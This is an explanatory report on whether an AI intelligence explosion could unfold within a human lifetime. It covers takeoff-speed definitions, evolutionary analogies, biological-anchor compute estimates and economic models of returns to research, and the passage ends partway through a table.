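# Can an intelligence explosion happen within a human lifetime? Takeoff speed and what limits it

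## What is an intelligence explosion, and how is its speed measured?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid increase in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI) in which AI systems themselves do the research that improves AI. Each better system does better research, which produces a still better system. The idea dates from the first years of electronic computing. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that once machines could think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (reprinted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism in 1959 and named it in 1965.

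An intelligence explosion was long a thought experiment, but AI now does some of the work of AI research. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) lists systems that have found better optimisation methods for training neural networks, designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices, and helped to write the code of new AI systems and run experiments to improve them. How long an escalation would take has therefore become a practical question. Researchers call the escalation "takeoff", and its length matters because people have to respond during it. In his *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), Tom Davidson argues that a short takeoff leaves less time between the first clear evidence of danger and the point of no return, leaves less time for safety research on systems that resemble the dangerous ones, and makes it more likely that one company or country ends up far ahead of the rest.

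### Good's argument

Good made his case in a few sentences of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. With the unstated steps put in, it runs like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
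4. Each better machine is also a better designer, so it can design its own successor, which can design the next.
5. **(This step needs support.)** The successors arrive at a rising pace, because each gain in ability speeds up the search for the next gain by more than the growing difficulty of the search slows it down.

Conclusion: machine intelligence escalates, and "the intelligence of man would be left far behind".

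Good's definition and his premise about design more or less imply that such a machine could design better machines, and Ord points out that the repetition of this process is implicit in Good. But the definition and premise don't establish that the pace would rise, although Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Even a superb designer of machines could make smaller gains with each redesign. Suppose the first redesign makes the machine 20% better, the second 10%, the third 5%, and so on, with the gain halving each time. No machine in the series would ever be more than about 46% better than the first, even though each would improve on its predecessor. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of Good's passage in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, arguing that no explosion need follow if ideas become harder to find or if the loop has to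 wait for some scarce input.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom treats the rate of improvement as the effort going into improving a system divided by the difficulty of improving it. After a point he calls crossover, most of the effort comes from the system itself, so the effort grows as the system improves. If the difficulty does not grow much in the meantime, improvement speeds up. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, lays out this argument in ten steps, which its author does not find convincing. According to the guide, the most contested step is the assumption that fast progress before crossover will either be explosive already or bring crossover close, but many projects attract money and talent without ever supplying most of their own inputs.

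### From helpful tool to automated laboratory

Recursive self-improvement is when AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build the next ones. Ord uses the term for the whole range, from humans doing nearly all of the work to AI doing all of it, and whether the gains escalate or fade. Cunningham and colleagues cite one stricter recent usage, which reserves the term for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. They note that under the loosest usage, almost any technology since the dawn of humanity would qualify.

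At the weak end of the range, the feedback loop exists but has almost no effect. In a hypothetical example from the reading-group guide, Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its own staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. Google then saves 0.05% of its working time, so its next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast as the last. A tool that helped with everything the staff did would speed up the next improvement far more.

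It is tempting to think that acceleration must begin once AI does all of the work, but it need not. Imagine a laboratory that replaces 1,000 human researchers with AI systems that do exactly the same research at the same cost. Automation is complete and progress continues at the old rate. What happens next depends on two things pulling against each other. Software improvements enlarge the AI workforce, since halving the computation that an AI researcher needs doubles the number of them that the same chips can run. Meanwhile the easy discoveries run out. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, Cunningham and colleagues observe, steady progress has required an ever-growing research effort, so the second force is not a small one. (The equations that decide between the two come later.)

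Acceleration can also begin before full automation. Cunningham and colleagues define a *self-sustaining acceleration* as one in which AI systems are enough to keep progress speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips. Humans may still be doing some of the research, as long as the acceleration doesn't depend on adding more of them. Even if AI matched human researchers at equal cost, regulation or slow adoption could keep the humans employed.

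"Intelligence explosion" has a narrow sense and a wide one. Cunningham and colleagues use the narrow sense, in which AI capabilities go to infinity in a finite time. The philosopher David Chalmers uses a wider sense in *The Singularity*, where he means a rapid increase to superintelligence, or intelligence far above the human level, as each generation of systems creates a more intelligent one. Ord also speaks of rapidly escalating capabilities. He is not sure that anyone in the field believes a real quantity will reach infinity, and those who use models that go to infinity expect them to break down first. The rest of this report uses the wide sense because it is the useful one for a question about human lifetimes. A thousandfold rise in capability over two years would be an explosion by any ordinary standard, even if it then levelled off.

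Sources also differ on what explodes. *Against the singularity hypothesis* takes the quantity to be the general intelligence of artificial agents. Many of the mathematical models instead track how cheaply AI can do the work of a human researcher, which is easier to measure. Ord calls the result an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion", meaning more and more researchers of the same quality rather than better ones. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since the AI workforce could always spend part of its effort on becoming more intelligent.

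### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. Developing one starts with research experiments. Staff at an AI company test ideas such as a different network design, a cleaner collection of training text, or a new training schedule on small models. Most of the ideas fail, and every trial uses time on the company's chips. The computation used for these experiments is called experimental compute.

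The company then runs its best recipe at full scale, a stage called pretraining. A neural network is essentially a very large set of adjustable numbers. The network guesses the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, and after each batch of guesses a training program adjusts the numbers to make the right answers more likely. Next, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, a checker scores the attempts, and the training program makes the successful kinds of attempt more frequent. The company then deploys the finished model, running many copies for customers and its own researchers. When copies write code and run experiments for the next model, they complete the loop.

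Cunningham and colleagues draw this as a diagram of inputs. Better algorithms, training compute and data together raise a model's capabilities. Those capabilities combine with human labour, compute for experiments and compute for running the model to produce better algorithms.

Four terms let us quantify the loop. *Algorithmic efficiency* measures how little computation is needed to reach a given capability, and it doubles when the computation needed halves. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the computation needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Efficiency therefore doubled roughly every nine months. The figure covers only text prediction at one fairly low level of skill, and they warn that a fuller account would have to consider practical abilities and whether the gains differ between small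 and large models.

*Effective compute* is physical computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A company that triples the computation in its largest training run and doubles the efficiency of its algorithms raises its effective compute sixfold. An *order of magnitude* is a factor of ten, so growth from 1,000 to 1,000,000 is three orders of magnitude. The 700-fold gain since GPT-2 is slightly less than three orders of magnitude.

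*Elasticity* is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. If 1% more researchers produce 0.5% more discoveries a year, the elasticity is 0.5. If it stays at 0.5, doubling the number of researchers multiplies yearly discoveries by 2<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 1.4, and doubling yearly discoveries requires four times as many researchers.

### When does the clock start and stop?

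Bostrom measures takeoff speed by the time between human-level machine intelligence and superintelligence. He calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in 2018 to measure takeoff speed by the world economy instead. In his definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. A doubling in four years needs growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% in recent times, so in a slow takeoff people live through several years of very unusual growth before it reaches 100% a year. Kokotajlo, in an analysis for the research group AI Impacts, asked whether history offers any jump too abrupt to count as slow. He found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC,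 having never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. The other case lies between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of agriculture, a period for which records are thin. The Industrial Revolution does not qualify, because each doubling of output between 1100 and 1913 took between a third and a half as long as the one before, according to Davidson's calculations. A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would have no precedent in the past 5,000 years.

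Davidson's own measure, which he also set out in a 2023 summary for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is the time between when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and when it could readily automate all of them. He weights each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to make the necessary adjustments and could do so within a year, and "automate" means that there are enough chips to run AI in place of every human who does the task. He admits that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. A single success such as self-driving cars could be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the world. The period he measures ends at about the point where Bostrom's begins. Davidson thinks the larger disagreement is about the earlier period, from AI that is below human level but already hugely useful to AI that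 can do everything.

He also separates the takeoff of capabilities from the takeoff of their impact on the world. Either can be faster. Regulation may hold back a powerful technology for decades, or firms may adopt advanced systems faster than they adopted crude ones. Economic output is a lagging and sometimes misleading measure of capability. In Davidson's economic model, even unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold as long as the stock of machines and buildings and the level of technology stay fixed.

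### One history, different verdicts

Suppose AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks in year 0 and all of them in year 6. Each further advance needs longer and costlier experiments, so superintelligence arrives only in year 31. Meanwhile, licensing rules and a shortage of robots keep AI out of most of the economy. World output grows by 4% a year through year 13, by 10% in year 14 and by 25% in year 15. Then the obstacles are overcome, and output doubles in year 16.

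| Definition | Start | End | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Human-level AI (year 6) | Superintelligence (year 31) | 25 years: slow |
| Christiano | First four-year doubling of output | First one-year doubling of output | No four-year doubling comes first: fast |
| Davidson | AI could automate 20% of cognitive tasks (year 0) | AI could automate 100% (year 6) | Six years |

Output rises by only 49% in the four years before the great doubling, so this takeoff counts as "fast" under Christiano's test. The essay *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a similar case, in which AI develops gradually but has no major effect on the economy until it is nearly transformative.

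If the obstacles instead give way early, so that output grows by 20% a year from year 8 and still doubles in year 16, the takeoff changes from "fast" to "slow" under Christiano's definition, because four years at 20% are enough for a doubling. Yet nothing in the laboratories has changed, and the economy has sped up *sooner*. This oddity prompted the title of another online post, *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*. A contributor to that discussion prefers to describe the time between named levels of capability as long or short, such as the time from AI that triples the output of research staff to AI that makes the best human scientists obsolete.

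The word "gradual" can be as misleading as "slow", because progress can be continuous and still be fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a review of Davidson's work, compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which rises continuously but steeply.

Naming the start and end points of each duration avoids most of this trouble. Four bands are enough to sort the durations: under a year, one to ten years, decades (from ten years to about 80), and longer than a human lifetime. These bands are also finer than Bostrom's labels, under which a three-month takeoff and a nine-year takeoff are both "moderate". In the imagined history, going from 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them falls in the one-to-ten-year band, and going from human-level AI to superintelligence takes decades.

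## What does the slow evolution of human intelligence tell us about the speed of AI?

As far as anyone knows, human-level intelligence has evolved on Earth only once, and it took a very long time. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) dates the first nervous systems in our ancestry to about 600 million years ago. One natural conclusion is that machines will also need ages to become much more intelligent. Others conclude from the same history that machines could get there quickly, because the last stretch, from apes to people who could fly to the Moon, was short.

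### Three clocks

Genetic evolution is the slowest of the processes that made modern humans. It took about five million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an early upright ape, to us. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) puts 3.2 million of those years before *Homo erectus* and 1.8 million after. Culture accumulates over thousands of years. People began to farm about 12,000 years ago, to write about 5,000 years ago and to print books in Europe in the 1450s. Individual learning is much faster. Cotra allows a billion seconds, or about 32 years, for a person to get from infancy to peak productivity.

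AI training has something in common with all three. It can be compared to genetic evolution because a new neural network starts with random numbers, whereas a baby may be born with a feel for faces, for the structure of language and for how objects move. Training has to supply what evolution gave the baby as well as what the baby learns in childhood. This is consistent with the huge amounts of data that neural networks need. By Cotra's count, GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of reading, and AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, trained on 10,000 lifetimes of experience.

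The case for comparing AI training to a lifetime's learning, rather than to evolution, is that evolution keeps only the genes. They build a brain that learns for decades, but what it learns isn't passed on genetically when it dies. Quintin Pope argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that such a process was bound to produce a sudden jump once learners could build on what earlier learners had discovered, as humans did through culture. In AI training, every adjustment changes the learner itself, and each step builds on the last. Pope therefore thinks human evolution is a very bad guide to how AI capabilities will grow.

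A language model is trained on a large part of what people have written down, so a single training run gives it thousands of years of accumulated culture. It has already made much of the gain that separated humans from chimpanzees.

A single training run seems most like lifetime learning, though the network starts with less built in than a baby does. I. J. Good's successive machines aren't relevant to that case. But an intelligence explosion would involve a long series of models, with methods passed from one to the next. That looks more like culture than like evolution or lifetime learning, and culture is also the process whose speed has changed most.

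### Did better minds become harder to build?

Yudkowsky uses the hominid record to support the weak step in Good's argument, that a mind's ability to find improvements to itself grows at least as fast as their difficulty. If improvements had become much harder as hominids grew more intelligent, later advances should have taken far longer than earlier ones or required far bigger brains. But the interval from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* was shorter than the one before it, and a human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky infers that most of the difference in intelligence comes from better "algorithms", meaning the way the brain is organised, and that the returns to improving them did not fall steeply.

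He then considers a mind that improves itself. Natural selection has no foresight and, he argues, worked in much the same way throughout the evolution of mammals. If fairly steady outside pressure produced steady gains, a designer that becomes more able with each gain should produce accelerating ones. He expects a self-improving AI either to get stuck early, because it is too weak to find significant improvements, or to get past that stage and undergo a fast intelligence explosion.

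The growth of the hominid brain is a second piece of evidence. Brains grew even though they use a lot of energy, about 20% of the body's total in humans. If extra thinking had been worth little, brains would have shrunk as they became more efficient, because less tissue could have done the same thinking. Yudkowsky compares this growth to the way cheap electric light can lead people to spend more on lighting, because each extra lamp gives more light for the money.

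An obvious objection is that years are a poor measure of effort. Competition between hominids probably came to depend more and more on brains, so a million late years may have contained far more selection for intelligence than a million early ones. Yudkowsky answers with a standard result from population genetics. If a mutation raises its bearer's fitness by a fraction *s*, it has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading to the whole population, and the spread takes about

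2 ln(*N*) / *s* generations,

where *N* is the size of the population. With an advantage of 3% and a population of 500,000, the chance is 6% and the spread takes 875 generations. If the advantage drops to 0.3%, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time rises to 8,750 generations. So if each improvement had brought a much smaller benefit than the last, the evolution of the brain should have slowed almost to a halt. Yudkowsky allows for one way around this. If hominids competed for the cleverest mates, a tiny gain in intelligence could have brought a large gain in offspring, and the real returns to intelligence could have been falling unseen.

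This is decent evidence against a very steep fall in returns. It can't support a much stronger conclusion, because we have no unit for comparing the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* with the step from *Homo erectus* to us. We might be able to detect a tenfold change in difficulty from skulls and stone tools, but probably not a twofold one, and a change much smaller than tenfold can stall a feedback loop.

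It is also unclear how much of the human advantage comes from individual brains. No single brain could have worked out how to reach the Moon. There are many more humans than chimpanzees, and language lets humans pool what they learn. If the ability to accumulate knowledge is a threshold that a species crosses only once, AI can't repeat the jump by crossing it again. Yudkowsky accepts that hominids crossed such thresholds but doubts that all of them are behind us. For example, people can't copy a skill directly from one head to another or run thousands of duplicates of their best scientist. He seems right that further large gains are possible, but we can't infer from this when they would happen.

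Applying the argument to engineering also requires Yudkowsky's assumption that engineers can more easily do whatever natural selection could. Evolution has almost never produced a freely rotating wheel, because half a wheel is of no use to an animal, whereas a person can picture the whole wheel before making any of it. But even if engineers find every stage easier, the relative lengths of the stages could differ from evolution's. Yudkowsky considers a future in which people need 80 years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* and another 90 to reach *Homo sapiens*. He says this would astonish him, since selection took far longer over the first part than the second, but he concedes that it is conceivable. AI did not follow this route. Language models could write passable essays before robots could tidy a kitchen, so there was never a *Homo erectus* stage from which to measure the time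 to *Homo sapiens*.

### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano explains the sudden rise of humans differently. He argues that for most of animal history, natural selection did not favour a talent for technology, because that was not what left more descendants. Chimpanzees are bad at engineering because their ancestors were never selected for it. Once selection began to favour the abilities behind culture, easy improvements were available. AI developers, by contrast, aim for usefulness all along, so Christiano thinks "progress in usefulness is much more likely to be linear" (quoted in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*). In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he also argues that before anyone builds a very powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse version that would already transform the world.

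In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo divides this reply into two claims. The first, which he gives a probability of about 50%, is that human progress would have been much less abrupt if selection had favoured culture from the start. The second, which he puts at about 30%, is that AI developers will keep pursuing every simple change that makes their systems much more capable. He stresses that both numbers are rough.

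Ngo's doubts about the evolutionary claim come from asking why other animals have so little culture. Evolution may not have selected for it, because language is no use to an animal with nobody to talk to and because listeners can't easily tell whether a speaker is honest. Ngo gives this explanation, the one most favorable to Christiano's view, a 45% chance of being the most important. He gives 40% to the possibility that culture is useful only to animals that are already good at other things, and 15% to the possibility that it needs complicated mental machinery.

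A calculation shows how the benefits of culture could increase suddenly. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the skill passes through an average of ten learners before someone gets it wrong. At 95% the average is 20, and at 99% it is 100. A modest improvement in memory or attention could therefore make traditions last much longer, even if selection had favoured culture all along. One commenter objects that some skills are easier to copy than others, so the number of skills people pass on might still rise smoothly. Ngo accepts this as a good point and agrees that the argument isn't conclusive.

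Another commenter, Rohin, defends Christiano with an analogy. Someone studies physics for years, then needs abstract algebra for a research problem and picks it up quickly. Their knowledge of algebra jumps suddenly, but their knowledge of physics, which is what they were trying to learn, does not. On this view, technological ability jumped in the same way during human evolution, without a jump in what evolution was selecting for.

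Part of Christiano's claim about developers is easier to accept. AI companies want products that people will pay for, and apes were under no comparable pressure. Pretraining, however, rewards predicting text, and developers make models useful through their choices about what to train and how. Developers can also miss a simple and powerful idea for years. If the stock of chips grows in the meantime, discovering that idea could still cause a jump in capability.

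Christiano's point weakens the inference from "humans appeared suddenly" to "superintelligence will appear suddenly", but it is much weaker evidence for a long takeoff. Ngo remarks that even Christiano's continuous takeoff is much faster than any mainstream view predicts, and that Christiano's and Yudkowsky's views are closer to each other than to most other people's. They disagree about how abrupt the change will be and how much warning people will get, but neither position implies that the takeoff will last longer than a lifetime.

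### Counting the computation

In 2020 Cotra used the comparison with biology to estimate how much computation it would take, with that year's methods, to train a "transformative" model, one that could raise world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. The human brain shows that some amount is enough, but as the research institute Epoch AI notes in a guide to her work, there is no single obvious answer to how much computation "trained" the brain. Cotra used six answers, which she called anchors. The two below are at opposite ends of the range.

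| | Lifetime anchor | Evolution anchor |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | One brain growing up | All the brains in our ancestry |
| Operations per second | 10<sup>15</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> (10<sup>21</sup> worm-like animals at 10<sup>4</sup> each) |
| Duration in seconds | 10<sup>9</sup> (about 32 years) | 10<sup>16</sup> (hundreds of millions of years) |
| Total operations | 10<sup>24</sup> | 10<sup>41</sup> |

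The lifetime and evolutionary totals differ by 17 orders of magnitude. A computing cluster that performs 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second would take under three hours to complete the first and about 30 trillion years to complete the second.

Cotra raised the median of the lifetime estimate to 10<sup>27</sup>, partly because neural networks need so much more data than people do, and then to 10<sup>28</sup>, reasoning that if a much smaller amount were enough, some company would already have trained such a model. She left the evolution estimate at 10<sup>41</sup>, although she thought engineers could use far less computation, for example by simulating smaller populations. AlphaStar's entire training run used less computation than she estimated for one second of evolution, yet AlphaStar can do far more than the jellyfish-like creatures at the start of the evolutionary history she considered.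 She gave most weight to other anchors, whose medians lie between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>38</sup>, and thought there was about a 10% chance that even the evolutionary total would be too small.

Later events confirmed her doubts about the raw lifetime figure. Google trained its language model PaLM in 2022 with about 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, more than her estimate of the brain's total, and PaLM did not transform the economy. In the same year Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. According to *Bio Anchors*, Yudkowsky, one of her critics, thinks the right comparison for training lies somewhere between evolution, which finds good designs by blind chance, and a human childhood. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) reviews the criticisms and proposes an alternative estimate based on thermodynamics.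 Forecasters in a tournament also supplied figures for some of Cotra's inputs. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that their overall timelines were longer than those her model produced from these figures, so they evidently did not rely on the model alone.

We could use even a perfect anchor only to estimate when the first transformative model might become affordable, not how quickly better ones would follow. The amount of compute needed also keeps falling. If it halved every nine months, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues found for GPT-2's level of text prediction, better algorithms alone would cover the 13 orders of magnitude between Cotra's two adjusted medians in about 32 years. There is no good reason to expect the pace to stay that steady over so large a reduction, but if it did, a computation that took evolution hundreds of millions of years could shrink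 enough to fit within a lifetime.

### Past accelerations

The economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that over the last million years the growth rate of the human population was roughly proportional to its size, as Ord recounts. A larger population produced more ideas and so better technology, which could feed more people. Under this rule, each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first takes 1,000 years, the second takes 500 and the third 250, so the population would become infinite after 2,000 years.

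Population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen by more than half, although there are now more than twice as many people to have ideas. Richer parents chose to have fewer children, which broke the link between better technology and more inventors. Some people expect AI to restore that link, because a company can turn money and better software into more AIs that do research without waiting for children to grow up. Kremer's result lends some support to the idea that such a feedback loop can accelerate growth, but the later slowdown shows that breaking one link can end the acceleration.

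The economist Robin Hanson divides the same past into separate modes of growth, each with a fairly constant doubling time. The human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, about every 900 years under farming, and about every 15 years under industry. Growth sped up nearly 300-fold in the transition to farming and 60-fold in the transition to industry. If another transition brought a speed-up in the same range, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. Yudkowsky notes that Hanson has forecast doubling times of between a month and a year without assuming any machine more intelligent than a person.

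Two transitions, to farming and to industry, are very few from which to derive a law, but they do show that the growth rate of the past century isn't a fact of nature. Both were slow. Farming spread over thousands of years, and the speed-up that ended in industrial growth lasted for centuries, so nobody lived through the whole of either. The case for a faster transition next time depends on measuring its length in doubling times instead of calendar years. If the rise of industry took 250 years, that was less than a third of one doubling time under farming, and the same fraction of a 15-year doubling time is about four years. By that measure the next transition would fit easily into a lifetime, but nothing in the two past cases tells us which measure is right.

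Tim Tyler's *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now* describes one long process rather than Hanson's separate modes. Tyler argues that people and machines together already form a system that improves itself, since nobody could design a modern processor without computers. He traces the explosion back to the first brains and quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated that the largest nervous systems doubled in size about every 15 million years after the Cambrian explosion, some 550 million years ago. Moravec estimated that the processing power of robot controllers doubles every year or two. Tyler expects no sudden speed-up when humans stop taking part, because by then machines will be writing most of the code and people will only be reviewing it, less and less often.

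On that definition, an intelligence explosion can't fit into a lifetime, because it has already lasted half a billion years. But Moravec's two rates differ by a factor of about ten million, and people who ask about takeoff want to know whether another such change will happen. Tyler's account of the handover is more useful, though it may underestimate how much progress could accelerate. If human review takes most of the time for each improvement, removing it could speed up progress a great deal, even when machines already write all of the code.

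### What the comparison can settle

Evolution does show that variation and selection can produce general intelligence without a designer who already understands minds. But the search may have been extremely lucky, since nobody exists to notice the planets where it failed. Yudkowsky considers this possibility by imagining many lockpickers who each have five hours to open five locks, every one of which would normally take longer than that. The few who succeed will have spent similar amounts of time on each lock on average, even if some locks were much harder than others. Likewise, if intelligence required several such improbable steps, they should be spread across billions of years, so the few million years from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* probably didn't include one. Luck may well hide how hard it was to evolve complex cells or animals, but it is less likely to hide a great barrier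 between apes and people.

Fossils contain no information about how fast engineers can improve AI, because evolution and engineering have different delays. At 25 years per generation, the gene that needs 875 generations to spread takes about 22,000 years, and most of that time is animals growing up and having young. An AI company has to wait for each round of improvement to finish, and for its systems to learn whatever they can learn only by acting in the world.

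## When does self-improvement speed up, and when does it stall?

In a fully automated laboratory, the AI workforce grows as the software improves, but each improvement takes more research than the last. When the stock of chips stays fixed, so that only better software can enlarge the workforce, the feedback is called the software loop. (Training delays and the need for experiments also slow the loop, but they come later.)

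*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses a toy model to show how the two forces can balance. A single AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the next doubling takes only three papers and the one after that takes 4.5, the doublings last 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months. If this second pattern continued forever, all the doublings would fit within eight months, so progress in the model would become infinite at that point.

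Research gets harder in both versions. Progress speeds up if the work needed for each doubling grows by less than a factor of two and slows down if it grows by more, because the workforce doubles each time.

### Jones's equation

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for the growth of technology, which Ord and others now apply to AI:

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>1−β</sup>

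Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency and d*A*/d*t* is how fast it rises. *L* is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ (lambda) is the elasticity of progress with respect to labour. It is 1 if researchers duplicate no effort. At 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them repeat each other's work or lose time coordinating, which economists call "stepping on toes".

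The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, an effect called "fishing out". It is easiest to see after dividing both sides by *A*, which gives the growth rate:

(d*A*/d*t*) / *A* = δ × *L*<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>−β</sup>

If β is 0.5 and the human staff never grows, each doubling of efficiency divides the growth rate by 2<sup>0.5</sup>, so the next doubling takes 41% longer. If the first doubling takes four months, ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) take 25 years.

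AI researchers change this because their number depends on *A*. If *C* is the computation available for running them, the labour they supply is

*L* = *C* × *A*

Putting this into Jones's equation gives

d*A*/d*t* = δ × (*C* × *A*)<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>1−β</sup> = δ × *C*<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>1+λ−β</sup>

With the chips fixed, δ and *C* are constants, and the exponent 1 + λ − β determines how the doubling time of efficiency changes. If the exponent is 1, efficiency grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time. The doubling time shrinks if the exponent is above 1 and grows if it is below 1. The exponent is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when λ/β is greater than 1.

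The ratio λ/β is the *returns to research*. In a field where efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, it is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Researchers can therefore estimate it from past human research, before any laboratory has automated its own.

The literature defines *r* in two ways. Ord's *r* is the exponent 1 + λ − β, while Eth and Davidson's is the ratio λ/β. Both equal 1 at the threshold, so it is easy to miss when they have been mixed up. But an *r* of 2 means that each doubling takes half as long as the last under Ord's definition, and 71% as long under Eth and Davidson's if no effort is duplicated.

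### Just above and just below the threshold

Two cases with similar numbers show what the threshold does and doesn't decide. Both begin with a doubling that takes four months.

| | Accelerating case | Slowing case |
|---|---|---|
| λ (duplicated effort) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| β (ideas getting harder to find) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Returns to research, λ/β | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Exponent, 1 + λ − β | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Length of each doubling, relative to the last | 0.933 | 1.072 |
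| Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | About 30 months | About 56 months |
| Time for 20 doublings (about a millionfold) | About 45 months | About 167 months |
| Time to reach infinity | About 60 months | Never |

Growth that eventually stalls can be very fast for years first. These cases differ greatly in the long run, but the first ten doublings take two and a half years in the faster case and a little under five in the slowing one. Even in the slowing case, then, a company would improve its software a thousandfold in under five years, five times as fast as the fixed human staff with the same β.

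In a more dramatic example from Eth and Davidson, full automation shortens the first doubling of software to one month, and returns to research are only 0.7. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. They compare this very roughly with the 64-fold yearly improvement in AI that they estimate for the time of writing, which combines hardware, spending and software.

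Returns to research, the ratio of λ to β, determine whether growth accelerates, but how sharply it accelerates depends on the gap between λ and β. If the ratio stays at 1.2 but λ is 0.12 and β is 0.1, each doubling takes 98.6% as long as the last, and the model reaches infinity in 24 years instead of five.

Ord shows that faster-than-exponential growth does not have to become infinite at a finite date. Jones's equation can produce that result because it gives *A* a constant exponent. If the speed of improvement were instead proportional to *A* × log(*A*), each doubling would take less time than the last, but the times would shrink only about as fast as the terms of the series 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4. Those terms add up to more than any finite number, so efficiency would never become infinite. It would still rise so fast that the distinction would probably matter little to a person living through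 it.

### Where the simple loop can break

The equation *L* = *C* × *A* rests on the strong assumption that doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles useful research labour. Cunningham and colleagues replace it with two links whose strength can vary, one from better algorithms to AI capabilities and one from those capabilities to total research effort. They multiply the strengths of both links by the returns to research, and growth accelerates if the product exceeds 1. If doubling efficiency raised research effort by only 41%, or half a doubling, returns to research would have to exceed 2. But if the doubling also made the AI researchers more insightful, effort could more than double, and returns below 1 would be enough.

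λ and β can also change over time. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up one part of the work until another part limits progress. Suppose two stages each account for half the computation needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts that stage's computation a thousandfold, the total falls by slightly less than half. Training efficiency would rise quickly, then level off just before doubling.

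Some parts of the loop also have little room to improve. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already reaches 50% of the chip's possible speed, research can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new networks, which take a lot of resources to test. Early acceleration in the easy parts would therefore be weak evidence that the whole loop had passed the threshold.

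### Estimating the returns to research

The simplest estimate divides the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research effort. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues studied whether ideas are getting harder to find. US productivity (roughly, output from given amounts of labour and capital) grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014, while their measure of research effort grew by 5.15%. The division gives 0.27. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reports that Bloom's team got about 0.32 using a somewhat different method.

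If AI software had returns that low and no duplicated effort, the loop would stall almost at once. If the first doubling took four months, the second would take 17 months, the third six years and the fourth 26 years.

The US figure may not be a good guide even to the US economy. Bloom's team measured research effort by dividing spending on intellectual property by the earnings of college-educated men. Productivity and this measure rose together so steadily that 67 years of data are about as useful for separating λ from β as three independent observations. When Erdil and colleagues fitted Jones's equation to the data, they couldn't rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that research effort, measured this way, had no effect on productivity. Research presumably does have an effect, so the measure is probably at fault. Bloom's team knew that research effort was hard to measure. They left out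 the falling price of light, an obvious case to study, because they couldn't work out how to count all the research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs that contributed to it.

Erdil and colleagues also estimated returns for several kinds of software, which are closer to the question.

| Field and period | Measure of progress | Measure of research effort | Returns to research |
|---|---|---|---|
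| US economy, 1948–2014 | Productivity | Research spending divided by wages | 0.25 (standard error 0.06) |
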